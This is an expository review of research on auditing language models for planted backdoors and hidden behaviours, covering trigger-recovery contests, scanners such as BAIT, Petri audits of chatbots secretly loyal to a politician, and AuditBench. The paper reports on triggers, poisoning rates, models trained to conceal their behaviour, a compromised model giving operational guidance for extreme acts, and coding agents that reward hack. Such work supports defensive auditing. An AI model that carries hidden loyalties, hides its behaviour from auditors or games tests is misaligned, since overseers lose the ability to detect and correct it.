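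Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores that the organisers averaged. One measured elicitation, or how closely the model's output matched the target when it received an entrant's string. The other, recall, measured how closely the entrants' strings resembled the planted triggers:

Recallᵢ = average over *y* in *Y*ᵢ of [ max over *x* in *X*ᵢ of BLEU(*x*, *y*) ].

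*Y*ᵢ is the set of planted triggers for target *i*, and *X*ᵢ is the set of strings the entrant submitted for it. BLEU scores two texts from 0 to 1 by how many short word sequences they share. For each planted trigger, the formula takes the BLEU score of the closest submission, then averages these scores.

A winning entry scored 0.987 for elicitation and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences similar to the published triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall, because some words would match by accident. The winners could therefore make the model print almost every target but had learned almost nothing about the triggers the organisers had planted.

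Most of the leading teams used optimisation methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG starts with an arbitrary string and uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which replacement tokens would make the target string more likely. It tests a sample of those replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. GCG needs the target string because each step measures how likely the model is to produce it.

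Straznickas and colleagues improved GCG by concentrating on the target's least likely tokens, since one wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from the target. They also tuned its settings, which cut the average time to find a working string from 120 seconds to 17. The team submitted 20 strings for each of 80 targets. Finding 1,600 strings on one processor would have taken about 53 hours at the original speed, exceeding the contest's two-day limit, and under eight hours at the new speed.

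### Why a working trigger need not be the planted one

Recall stayed low because many different strings can force the same output. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token strings produced a given target, 10⁴⁴ strings would work, and the organisers had planted just ten of them. A search that stops at the first working string it finds has almost no chance of finding one of those ten.

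When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers, it usually found a nearby string that made the target more likely. It failed to improve on about a third of the triggers in the smaller of the two models used for the final test, and on 5.5% in the practice model. Entrants tried other measures of success, but none singled out the planted triggers.

Knowing some of the triggers did make elicitation faster. Starting from a known trigger for one target often led quickly to a working string for an unrelated target, sometimes in one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues did not know why, but suggested that training might have linked the backdoors inside the model. They could not use this to recover the remaining triggers.

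A string that forces the target output can show that the model is capable of the behaviour, but not that somebody planted it. In another part of the contest, the same team used GCG to make an ordinary Llama 2 chatbot begin its answers with chosen words. This kind of search therefore needs a clean model for comparison too.

Straznickas and colleagues thought detecting a tampered model would be much easier than recovering its exact triggers, but the contest did not test this. They also noted that entrants had advantages a real auditor would lack, including the full list of bad outputs, some known triggers and the original model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the same contest and suggests that the gap between elicitation and recall grows with model size, though this is only a hypothesis.

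A later contest set a similar task for models that write code. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), entrants received the malicious code that each trigger should produce and five known trigger-target pairs for practice, and each trigger could be at most ten tokens long. The contest again scored recall and elicitation separately.

### Recovering triggers by comparing related models

Entrants in the SaTML contest recovered some planted triggers almost exactly. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five Llama 2 chatbots that refused harmful requests unless a secret string followed the request. Entrants knew this, and that their strings had to contain 5 to 15 tokens. A month before the deadline, the organisers added that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

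The two best teams used the fact, not included in the hints, that all five chatbots came from the same base model but had different triggers. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear unusually often in the training data. The teams could therefore compare the five chatbots to find tokens whose embeddings had changed unusually in only one of them.

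For four of the chatbots, the winning team narrowed a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. With 50 candidates, the number of possible five-token triggers falls from about 3 × 10²² to about 300 million, a reduction of roughly 47 bits. The team could then try random combinations and keep those that made the chatbot's answers more harmful.

The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. For another chatbot, the comparison produced only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Because the organisers had said that some triggers were readable, Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The planted trigger was the same phrase with an exclamation mark.

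The contest added up scores for the five chatbots, with lower totals for more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winner and runner-up scored −33.4 and −29.7, while the third-placed team, which did not compare the chatbots, scored −20.4. Rando and colleagues caution that auditors are unlikely to have several versions of a model with different backdoors to compare.

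The triggers were also easier to find because a quarter of the training examples were poisoned, whereas earlier work had found that 5% was enough for this kind of attack. Even so, one of the winner's strings shared no tokens with the planted trigger and made the chatbot's answers more harmful than the planted trigger did. The contest ranked teams by the harm their strings caused, so the string counted as a success.

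### Searching for an unknown target

Auditors of language models rarely have a list of targets. A language model can produce an enormous number of outputs, so Neural Cleanse's approach of trying every class does not carry over directly. BAIT, a scanner that a TrojAI team developed, instead assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed sequence of words.

A model trained to print a fixed sentence learns to continue that sentence once it has begun. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of the target, appending it to a set of ordinary prompts. It averages the model's next-token predictions across the prompts, keeps the most likely continuations and repeats the process. Normally the continuation depends on the prompt, but the rest of a planted sentence stays likely after every prompt. BAIT raises an alarm if it finds a sequence with a high enough average probability.

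The method doesn't need to find the trigger, and it tries only about 32,000 first tokens for a Llama 2 model, while there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences. In a test on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors, its average AUROC was 0.98. Five older methods that had to search for the trigger and target together averaged 0.61. One of them, GCG, had produced nearly every target in the 2023 challenge when it had the target strings. The two tests used different models and scores, but the contrast suggests that knowing the target made a large difference.

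BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find if the target changed with the prompt. For example, the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* makes a model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, so the model's output differs from question to question. A later TrojAI round used triggers that made a model answer normally and then advertise an invented product related to the question. The model wrote advertisements that were not in its training data.

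Other recent scanners require more information from the auditor. The method in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) takes a suspected response and a maximum trigger length, then ranks possible triggers. It penalises words that naturally lead to the response, so an ordinary association does not look like a backdoor. If the maximum length is too short, the method may find only part of the trigger, though that can be enough to detect the backdoor.

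The text-classifier scanner in *BadLLM-TG* (2026) first has to identify the target class. It does so by training a model on the poisoned data and observing how the model learns, so the auditor needs the training data as well as the finished model.

A scanner's token list can also leave out the trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares inversion methods on language models that classify text. The researchers could not test PICCOLO, an older scanner, on the trigger "mb" because PICCOLO's token list did not include it. Several other older methods found this one-token trigger in some settings. They fell furthest behind the paper's new method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

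*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) shows that recognising a trigger is much easier than finding one. The researchers scored candidate triggers by how strongly each disturbed the model's internal processing. When the true trigger was on a list of 192 candidates, it ranked first for every compromised model they tested, and the same tokens had no unusual effect on the original models. But a search that started from random tokens and improved them step by step never found the trigger, because strings unrelated to it all scored about equally badly and gave the search no direction. The researchers recommend the method for checking suspected triggers, not for discovering new ones.

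Auditors can also ask a model to name its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains compromised models to do this, using prompts that describe the type of attack. For a backdoor that disables safety rules, the auditor tells the model that a hidden word, phrase or sentence may make it answer a request it should refuse, then asks for possible triggers. The auditor therefore supplies the target and the trigger's general form, leaving only the wording for the model to find.

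Some triggers have no particular wording. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that edits a model's weights so that a topic, such as computer science, disables its safety rules. A search over strings might find one that mentions the topic, but the auditor would still have to work out that other strings on the same topic have the same effect.

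## Experiments that give auditors successive hints

Public contests usually hold entrants' knowledge constant, so they cannot show how much one more fact would have helped. A few experiments measure this directly by auditing the same models several times with different information. In the most detailed one, Lamerton and Roger tested five levels of auditor knowledge on the chatbots that are secretly loyal to politician A.

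| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | A hidden objective |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | A principal, a trigger and a behaviour |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the trigger | The principal and the behaviour |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | The trigger and the behaviour |
| 5 | Both the trigger and the principal | Confirmation of the loyalty |

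Levels 3 and 4 each add a different fact to level 2. Lamerton and Roger treat level 5, which includes both facts, as an upper limit because a real auditor would hardly ever start with both.

### Scripted questions about the loyalty

At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five scripted techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalty. They wrote the opening of its answer, ending in words such as "My loyalty is to", and let it finish, then did the same with the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad. They left out the chat formatting and had the model continue the words "The assistant has a secret loyalty to". They also wrote a single message and had the model write both sides of the conversation that followed.

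Each technique had ten prompts per level, and the prompts at higher levels included the facts the auditor knew. Every model answered each prompt three times, which gave 30 answers per technique and 150 in total at each level. An AI judge picked out possible detections, which the researchers then checked by hand.

No technique detected the loyalty in any model at levels 1, 2 or 3. Auditors who knew exactly what would trigger the behaviour did no better than auditors who knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 4, questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly gave the best result and detected the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers (17%).

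The table shows the scripted results, averaged over all five techniques, and the results of automated audits. The last three models learned the loyalty from poisoned conversations mixed into a much larger number of ordinary ones.

| Compromised model | Loyalty appears in test conversations | Scripted, principal known | Scripted, both facts known | Automated, both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
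| 1.5 billion parameters | 70% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 40% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 70% | 6.0% | 16.7% | 40% |
| 7 billion, trained without near misses | 77% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 70% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% of data poisoned | 61.5% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poisoned | 64.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 15% |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poisoned | 55.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

If a model detects nothing in 30 answers, its true detection rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Pooling the five techniques lowers the limit to 2% for each model. Both figures assume that the answers are independent, but three answers to the same prompt are probably similar. If they were always alike, the 30 answers would count as only ten, and the limit for one technique would be 26%.

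The samples are also too small to rank the techniques. The 95% interval for the best level-4 result (7% to 34%) overlaps the interval for a technique with no detections (0% to 11%).

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is better supported. For the first four models in the table, the researchers found no detections in 600 answers at level 3 and 29 in 600 at level 4, too large a difference to be due to chance. The exact rates are less certain, because the paper's text reports 71 confirmed detections across all levels, while its detailed results add up to 103.

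In an earlier write-up, based on ten answers per technique, Lamerton and Roger reported that direct questioning never worked, even when the auditor knew the principal. In the later tests, on the same four kinds of model, it worked in 7% to 17% of answers. Even at the 17% rate, ten tries would all fail about one time in six, so ten failures from one model could be chance. But at the later rates, all four models would fail all ten tries only about 1% of the time, so something besides the sample size probably changed between the two tests.

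### Why the name helped more than the trigger

Lamerton and Roger did not test why the principal's name was the more useful fact, but their scoring may be one reason. An answer counted as a detection only if it named A, gave the right trigger and involved encouraging extreme acts. The model was given the trigger at level 3 but had to come up with the name itself, while at level 4 it was given the name and had to produce the rest.

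In one successful exchange with the largest model, the opening message stated that A was the model's target and asked what activated the loyalty. The model answered as if a supporter of A had written the message, and offered help with "high-impact actions". Without further prompting, it then wrote the user's next message, a request for concrete plans, and answered it with operational guidance.

A name is also harder to guess than this kind of trigger. An auditor looking for a political loyalty might well think of playing an angry supporter, but would have thousands of politicians to choose from. The three main models responded to the wrong politician in at most 1% of test conversations, so wrong guesses would have produced almost no clues. An auditor at level 3 could try names one by one, but would have to go through the whole list.

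The order would probably be reversed for a backdoor with a password. Lamerton and Roger's other model declared its love for A essentially every time a user said they were "getting fed up with this sunset". An auditor who knew that sentence would learn the principal's name from the first reply, but one who knew only the name would still have to find the sentence.

### Automated audits

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a general-purpose auditing agent that plans its own conversations. They gave it different instructions at each level, ran 20 audits per model and level, and read the transcripts to check whether the loyalty appeared. It never appeared at levels 1 to 3 and was rare at level 4. When Petri was given both facts, it elicited the loyalty in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models.

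Some of that jump may come from advice rather than facts. The level-5 instructions told Petri to play an ordinary person who was angry and desperate, not a polished political operative. They also told it that the model would drop its safety rules. The level-3 instructions contained neither point, but they alone listed a further condition for the trigger, that the conversation should look real and not like a researcher's test.

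Even full knowledge of the threat was sometimes not enough to detect it. The model with 12.5% poisoned data showed the loyalty in 61.5% of the prepared test conversations but in none of Petri's 20 fully informed audits. If Petri's conversations had elicited the loyalty at the same rate as the test conversations, the chance of 20 misses would have been about 1 in 200 million. Petri had an accurate description of the trigger but did not write conversations that activated the loyalty.

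For the smallest model, the fully informed audits were also misleading, because the untrained version looked loyal more often than the compromised one. Yet the untrained version had produced no detections in 150 scripted answers at level 5. The scripted prompts were mostly questions about a loyalty, while Petri played extreme supporters of A and pressed for help. Any harmful help the model gave in those conversations benefited A, because Petri asked it to help no other politician.

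Petri also scores transcripts for general problems, such as cooperation with misuse. In their earlier write-up, which used five audits per model and level, Lamerton and Roger found that the untrained models scored at least as badly as the compromised ones in the less informed audits, at levels 1 and 2. An auditor who suspected whichever model behaved worse would often have picked the untrained one. Lamerton and Roger suggest that training on near misses, in which the model refuses extreme requests, made the compromised models more cautious in general.

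### Swapping the principal's name

An auditor can check for this kind of error by repeating the audit and changing only the politician's name. A model that helps any extremist should respond about equally to every name, while a model loyal to A should respond more to A's name. The comparison uses only the suspect model, so the auditor doesn't need a clean reference model.

Lamerton and Roger ran this check on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. In fully informed Petri audits, A stood out on three of Petri's four measures of harm. A also led in the scripted tests, by nine detections to four over the closest substitute. With only 50 answers per name, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, so the agreement between the two kinds of test is more convincing than the scripted result alone.

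The check also depended on the trigger. When Petri was given the name but not the trigger, A no longer stood out, because the loyalty appeared too rarely for any name to differ from the rest.

The choice of substitute names also matters. The version trained without near misses responded to one politician from a similar political camp in 9 of 17 conversations, and to a more distant one in none of 11. Comparing A only with distant politicians would have suggested that the model was loyal to A alone, but it had apparently learned to favour a whole group. The same version also encouraged extreme users in 39% of conversations where the planned act would have hurt A, so an auditor would need to vary which side the user is on as well as the politician's name.

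### False positives from leading prompts

Several of the scripted techniques assume the model has a secret. A model made to continue the words "My loyalty is to" has to name somebody, whether or not it has a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger warned their AI judge that models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden objectives, and told it to accept only the exact loyalty they had planted.

This rule removes most invented confessions, but only someone who already knows the answer can apply it. A real auditor at level 1 would see confessed loyalties to various people and causes and could not tell which, if any, was true. The zero rates at levels 1 to 3 therefore do not measure how many false leads an auditor would have had to follow.

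Warning the auditor about the leading prompt does not solve the problem. Prasanna and colleagues told their AI auditor that the model might have no hidden behaviour and that its instructions had required it to claim a goal, but the false confessions described earlier still misled the auditor.

Scoring can similarly give the auditor too much credit. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues use an AI judge to decide whether a tool's output would help an auditor with no prior knowledge, but they show the judge the true behaviour first. Knowing the behaviour makes a faint clue easier to spot, although the instructions tell the judge to reject clues that a busy auditor would probably miss.

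Telling auditors how common a threat is can also affect how often they raise an alarm. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors examined records of research projects and were told to start from a 50% chance of sabotage. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 honest ones. At the same rates, if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, 1.6% of flags would be correct. Auditors who expected sabotage to be that rare might flag fewer projects, but the experiment did not test another starting probability.

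### Choosing the compromised model from a pair

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, gave auditors two similar models and told them that one was compromised. This was already a large hint, because the auditors only had to decide which one, and guessing would be right half the time. The team that built the models then released further hints about the hidden behaviour.

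In the first of six rounds, the models classified small images, and the compromised ones labelled any picture with a red triangle in one corner as a truck. The auditors' best method was to distort each picture slightly, in a way calculated to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. They tried 15 strengths of distortion and picked the model that was easier to push as the compromised one.

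| Method | Hint | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated distortion | None | 82% |
| Calculated distortion | Colour statistics of the poisoned data | 80–84% |
| Calculated distortion | Trucks are over-represented in the poisoned data | 100% |
| Random noise | None | 58% |
| Random noise | Trucks are over-represented in the poisoned data | 54% |

The truck hint's success is unlikely to be luck, because a method that was right 82% of the time would get all 50 pairs right only about once in 20,000 attempts. The hint probably worked by removing irrelevant comparisons. There are 90 ways to push a picture from one of the ten classes to another, and only nine of them end at "truck", so averaging over all 90 dilutes the effect of the backdoor. An auditor without the hint could have examined each target class separately and looked for one that stood out, as Neural Cleanse does.

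Because of the colour statistics, the auditors tried distorting only the red, green or blue part of each picture. This made almost no difference, although the trigger was red. The truck hint was correct, but it did not help the random-noise method, which compared how quickly each model's accuracy fell as noise increased, because that method could not detect the backdoor in the first place. Even when the method using calculated distortions chose correctly every time, the distortions did not look like a triangle, so they did not reveal the trigger.

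In another image round, only the desirable model had extra training to resist distortions of this kind. The same method distinguished the two models without a hint because it measured that resistance.

### Hints about language models

The other four rounds used language models, with one pair in each round. They are closer to case studies than to measurements.

| Hidden behaviour | What the hints disclosed | What the auditors found |
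|---|---|---|
| Secret instructions containing a user's personal details | A headline about a breach of user data | The full instructions, without using the hints |
| False cures for incurable diseases | Three prompts that the two models answer differently | Happier endings in stories about cancer, but not the false cures |
| Promotion of Tide detergent | One model may influence consumers | The promotion, and a trigger that was probably not real |
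| No knowledge of Harry Potter | One model does not know certain literature | The missing books |

In the round with secret instructions, the auditors suggested to the model that it had a private scratchpad and wrote the first words of its notes for it. One of ten attempts produced the complete instructions. When the auditors put a tag resembling the model's turn markers in front of those words, nearly every attempt produced the complete instructions. The auditors then confirmed the result by asking the model for the user's name, address and age.

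The auditors had already found part of the answer with a weaker method. When they asked the model to repeat "hello" as often as possible, it eventually addressed them as Daniel and mentioned Austin, both of which came from the secret instructions, but they did not consider this conclusive. The headline about user data might have helped them understand what they had seen, though they didn't need it to find the instructions. Another hint named a different base model from the one Balappanawar and colleagues describe using, so it may have been wrong.

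The medical round shows how an auditor can waste a correct hint. The compromised model recommended fake treatments whenever somebody asked about curing an incurable disease. One hint was that the two models responded differently when asked for an article about a scientific breakthrough. They differed because the compromised model tended to choose a medical topic. The auditors asked for an article about a breakthrough in astronomy, so the models could no longer choose different topics.

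Another hint led the auditors to request stories about a girl with cancer, and the compromised model's stories usually ended in recovery. The auditors still didn't find the false medical advice. They did identify the compromised model, but the hints played no part in this. The opposing team had mistakenly left components from fine-tuning in that model, which the other model lacked.

In the detergent round, a hint about influencing consumers led the auditors to ask about companies and products, and the model began to mention Tide. A vaguer hint, about questions with "general and specific solution paths", was less useful. The auditors had already noticed that one model gave shorter answers. They took the hint as confirmation that this mattered and investigated why the model stopped writing early. They also suspected that emojis triggered the advertising, but the opposing team did not mention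 such a trigger in its account of the training.

The hint about literature made the last round simple. The auditors took 1,000 popular book titles, measured how unlikely each was according to the model, and found that J. K. Rowling's books stood out. With the same hint, they also had the models review each other's lists of the best books, but this revealed nothing.

The auditors found the secret instructions without any hints. Those instructions were in the model's input, so it could repeat them. To find the other behaviours, which came from training, the auditors needed to know roughly what subject to ask about. The experiments therefore support a weaker conclusion than the abstract of the version presented at ICML, *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, which concludes that effective audits of language models require some hints.

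### Giving automated auditors more context

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra material helps Petri bring out bad behaviour in AI coding agents. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the audits had no correct answer to find. A panel of three AI judges scored how strongly each agent misbehaved, from 1 to 10.

Every auditor already knew which behaviour to look for: reward hacking (making a project's checks pass without doing the work), sycophancy (endorsing a faulty change under pressure from the user) or harmful compliance (building something harmful as part of an ordinary task). Some auditors also received an unrelated open-source codebase as inspiration for realistic scenarios. Others received transcripts of the agent's past runs on a benchmark for similar behaviour and the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark.

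Two models each audited two agents. The table gives the average scores for reward hacking, each based on about 20 audits.

| Auditor and agent | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

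When Slater and colleagues repeated the audits with the abstract alone, most of the increase seen with the transcripts remained. The transcripts added a little, mainly when Grok 4.5 was the audited agent. The abstract describes a setup in which an agent is given tests that contradict its instructions, so that it can pass only by cheating. Knowing this setup was apparently more useful to the auditors than seeing examples of that particular agent's past behavior.

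Adding the transcripts and abstract made no difference in a second set of audits, which used instructions that Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger had written for another project. These instructions described reward hacking in different terms. One possible explanation is that they already gave the auditors enough information to build a good test.

The codebase lowered the scores for both agents when Grok was the auditor. With GPT-5.6, the scores were already near the minimum and had little room to fall. In the second set of audits, a library of codebases lowered the scores in three of the four pairings. But when Slater and colleagues rescored those audits with the other project's yes-or-no grading, neither kind of material had a significant effect.

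Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have limited the auditor's imagination, or that agents cheat less when a scenario looks real. The judges did rate Grok's scenarios as more realistic when it had the codebase. If realism explains the lower scores, they may better reflect how the agents behave in ordinary use, and the codebase improved the audit even though it brought out less misbehaviour.

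Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. For harmful compliance, the codebase lowered one score from 6.5 to 3.8 and left another almost unchanged. GPT-5.6's safeguards blocked its harmful-compliance audits as a possible cybersecurity risk unless it had the codebase.

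### Whether detection can be plotted against knowledge

The scripted tests on the politician's chatbots come closest to giving a curve of detection rate against auditor knowledge. For the first four models in Lamerton and Roger's results, the detection rates at the five levels are 0%, 0%, 0%, 5% and 10%. But the order in which the auditor learns the trigger and the principal is arbitrary. Swapping them would put level 4 before level 3, and the rates would be 0%, 0%, 5%, 0% and 10%.

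The hints could be ranked by measuring each in bits, but the number of bits depends on the auditor's list of possibilities, and these auditors had no such list. A hint's value also depends on the method. For example, the value of the truck hint depended on which of the two ways of comparing image classifiers the auditor used. Partly correct hints are even harder to rank. Kane and colleagues, whose technique tests a guess about a model's behaviour, say it is unclear how close to correct the guess has to be.

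The three sets of experiments also measured detection in different ways, so their results cannot be plotted on the same scale. Lamerton and Roger counted how often a behaviour or confession appeared, Balappanawar and colleagues counted correct choices between two models, and Slater and colleagues averaged scores for misbehaviour that nobody had hidden.

The most helpful hints gave the auditor something to use directly in a test, such as a politician's name, a target class, a subject to ask about or a way to construct an impossible task. The colour statistics and the trigger without a name were also accurate, but the auditors could not use them to improve their tests with the methods they had. The misleading hints were either vague enough to fit what an auditor already suspected or, like the level-5 instructions, so specific that an auditor following them could produce the expected behaviour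 in a clean model.

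## Knowing how the model was trained

An auditor may know how a developer trained a model without having the training data. For the politician's chatbot, the auditor might know that the loyalty came from fine-tuning on synthetic conversations but have none of the 60,000 conversations. Another auditor might have all the files but no record of how the developer used them.

Knowing the training method can help an auditor choose which tools to try and decide how far to trust an audit that finds nothing. But the method does not reveal what the behaviour is, and cryptographers have proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who knows the training algorithm. The training data may openly describe or demonstrate the behaviour, but the auditor has to find the relevant part.

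### One behaviour, four training methods

AuditBench can be used to compare training methods because Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of its 14 behaviours into a Llama model in four ways. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Half of the 56 models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, showed the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. Some models only imitated answers that kept the secret, while others also learned, through a technique called KTO, from examples of confessions to avoid.

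An AI agent then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It was told that somebody had planted a specific behaviour, which is more than most real auditors know, but not what the behaviour was or how the model had learned it. The agent submitted up to ten guesses per audit and succeeded if any was right. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to false alarms, since a successful audit could include nine wrong guesses and all 56 models had a planted behaviour.

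| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, in batches | 53.2% |
| Answers with a prewritten opening, in batches | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from the auditing agent Petri | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues first found that chat alone succeeded in about 37% of audits. They later discovered an error in the KTO training data that made some models write the user's next message after their own answer, so they retrained those models and repeated all the experiments.

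The three best tools use a second AI model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without this helper, the same techniques did no better than chat. The helper's instructions, unlike the agent's, also contained a hint that the planted behaviour was not toxic but related to general worries about AI safety. This hint, rather than the larger number of prompts, may explain part of the improvement.

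The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and only imitated secretive answers, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and then had KTO training.

### Choosing a tool to fit the method

Text completion worked best on the models trained on documents, succeeding 86.6% of the time without KTO and 82.6% with it. The overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The tool probably works better on the document-trained models because it gives them plain text to continue, as their training did. The training against confessions used chat conversations, so it may have had less effect on plain text.

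Text completion was also the best tool on average, so an auditor who had seen these results would choose it even without knowing how the model was trained. For the hardest group, knowing the training method would hardly have helped, because no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat.

Knowing the training method would be more useful for interpreting a failed audit. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and can check each guess and reject the wrong ones. If the model learned from documents, a failed audit with text completion lowers the probability to about 1.7%, but if the model belongs to the hardest group, a failed audit with a typical tool lowers it only to about 8%.

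Knowing how the model was trained might also prompt an agent to use tools it would otherwise neglect. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered text completion without the helper, agents did not use it at all in two-thirds of audits. An agent that knew the model had been trained on documents would have had a reason to try it, but the researchers did not test this.

The tool that samples user messages shows how the training can reveal a trigger. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. An agent that could only chat had no particular reason to claim to work there, and it rarely found the behaviour. White-box tools did not help.

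The agent used the user-message tool to ask the model what a user might say, and the model wrote messages in which users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then posed as researchers from different companies and saw the favouritism. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 audits of a version of the model trained on conversations.

Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the training conversations had included users from Anthropic. The model cannot simply have been reciting those users' messages, because the researchers trained it to predict only the assistant's side of each conversation. It had apparently still learned what kind of user to expect. Training it not to confess changed what it said as the assistant, so it could probably still reveal this knowledge when writing the user's side.

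An auditor who knew that a model had learned from conversations might think of sampling the user's side of a conversation. In this case the auditor didn't need to know this, because the same tool succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of a version trained on documents.

### Evidence the auditor does not recognise

A tool can produce good evidence that the agent fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The AI judge that rated each tool's output knew which behaviour had been planted, but the agent did not, so it had to work out which of many oddities mattered.

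Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into features, each labelled with what it responds to. For a model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, the labels included AI governance and regulation. The auditing agent asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 when it could only chat with the model.

Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The labels again contained a relevant clue, the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. These questions did not bring out the cheating. An agent had to think of setting a task that the model could not solve honestly, whereas a question about regulation had been enough to bring out the first model's opinions.

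A tool can also come with assumptions about the threat. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for serious sabotage, which few AuditBench behaviours involve. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these audits, the agents asked questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

Petri helped with some behaviours. Agents with its transcripts detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But for the model that withholds information to protect animals, detections fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the transcripts. Petri also described one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery.

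### When the method is a poor guide

AuditBench's models may differ in how often they show their behaviour as well as in training method, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not match their versions for this. A model that shows its behaviour more often is easier to audit. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or mention submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a model showed the behaviour about equally often when triggered.

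In most comparisons across four white-box tools, one training method produced a much more readable model than another, but which method did so depended on the behaviour, the tool and the base model. An auditor who knew only the training method could not have predicted how difficult the audit would be.

Two patterns were more consistent. Models were often harder to read when researchers had mixed the behaviour into the developer's own training data instead of adding it afterwards. Models that had learned a behaviour by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still to read. Both results suggest that tests on ordinary model organisms may overstate how well these tools work.

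These findings do not contradict AuditBench's result for text completion, a black-box tool that Szablewski and colleagues did not test. But they make it risky to apply AuditBench's ranking of training methods to other models and tools.

Some of the variation may come from side effects of training. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined small models that followed a secret rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reason even when asked to explain itself. An auditor could easily mistake this damage from training for an attempt to hide the rule.

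Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models on pairs of better and worse answers, which preserved more of their general ability. The models whose ability improved most tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into likely next words.

### Knowing the base model

An auditor who knows which base model a developer started from can build one tool for all models fine-tuned from it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 versions of a Llama model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each version describe its own behaviour. The auditor attaches the adapter to a suspect model with the same base and asks the model how it is unusual.

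With the adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits. The next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison reached 53%, but the best tool in AuditBench's corrected results reached 58%, so the adapter's advantage may be very small. The auditor does not need to know how the developer fine-tuned the suspect model. The adapter worked on models trained on documents, although most of its own training examples came from models trained to imitate answers.

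The method works less well if the behaviour was already in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours, which the models described in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them after the adapter was built, but in 8% and 10% when they were in the base model from the start. An auditor who is wrong about which stage of training introduced a behaviour may therefore miss it.

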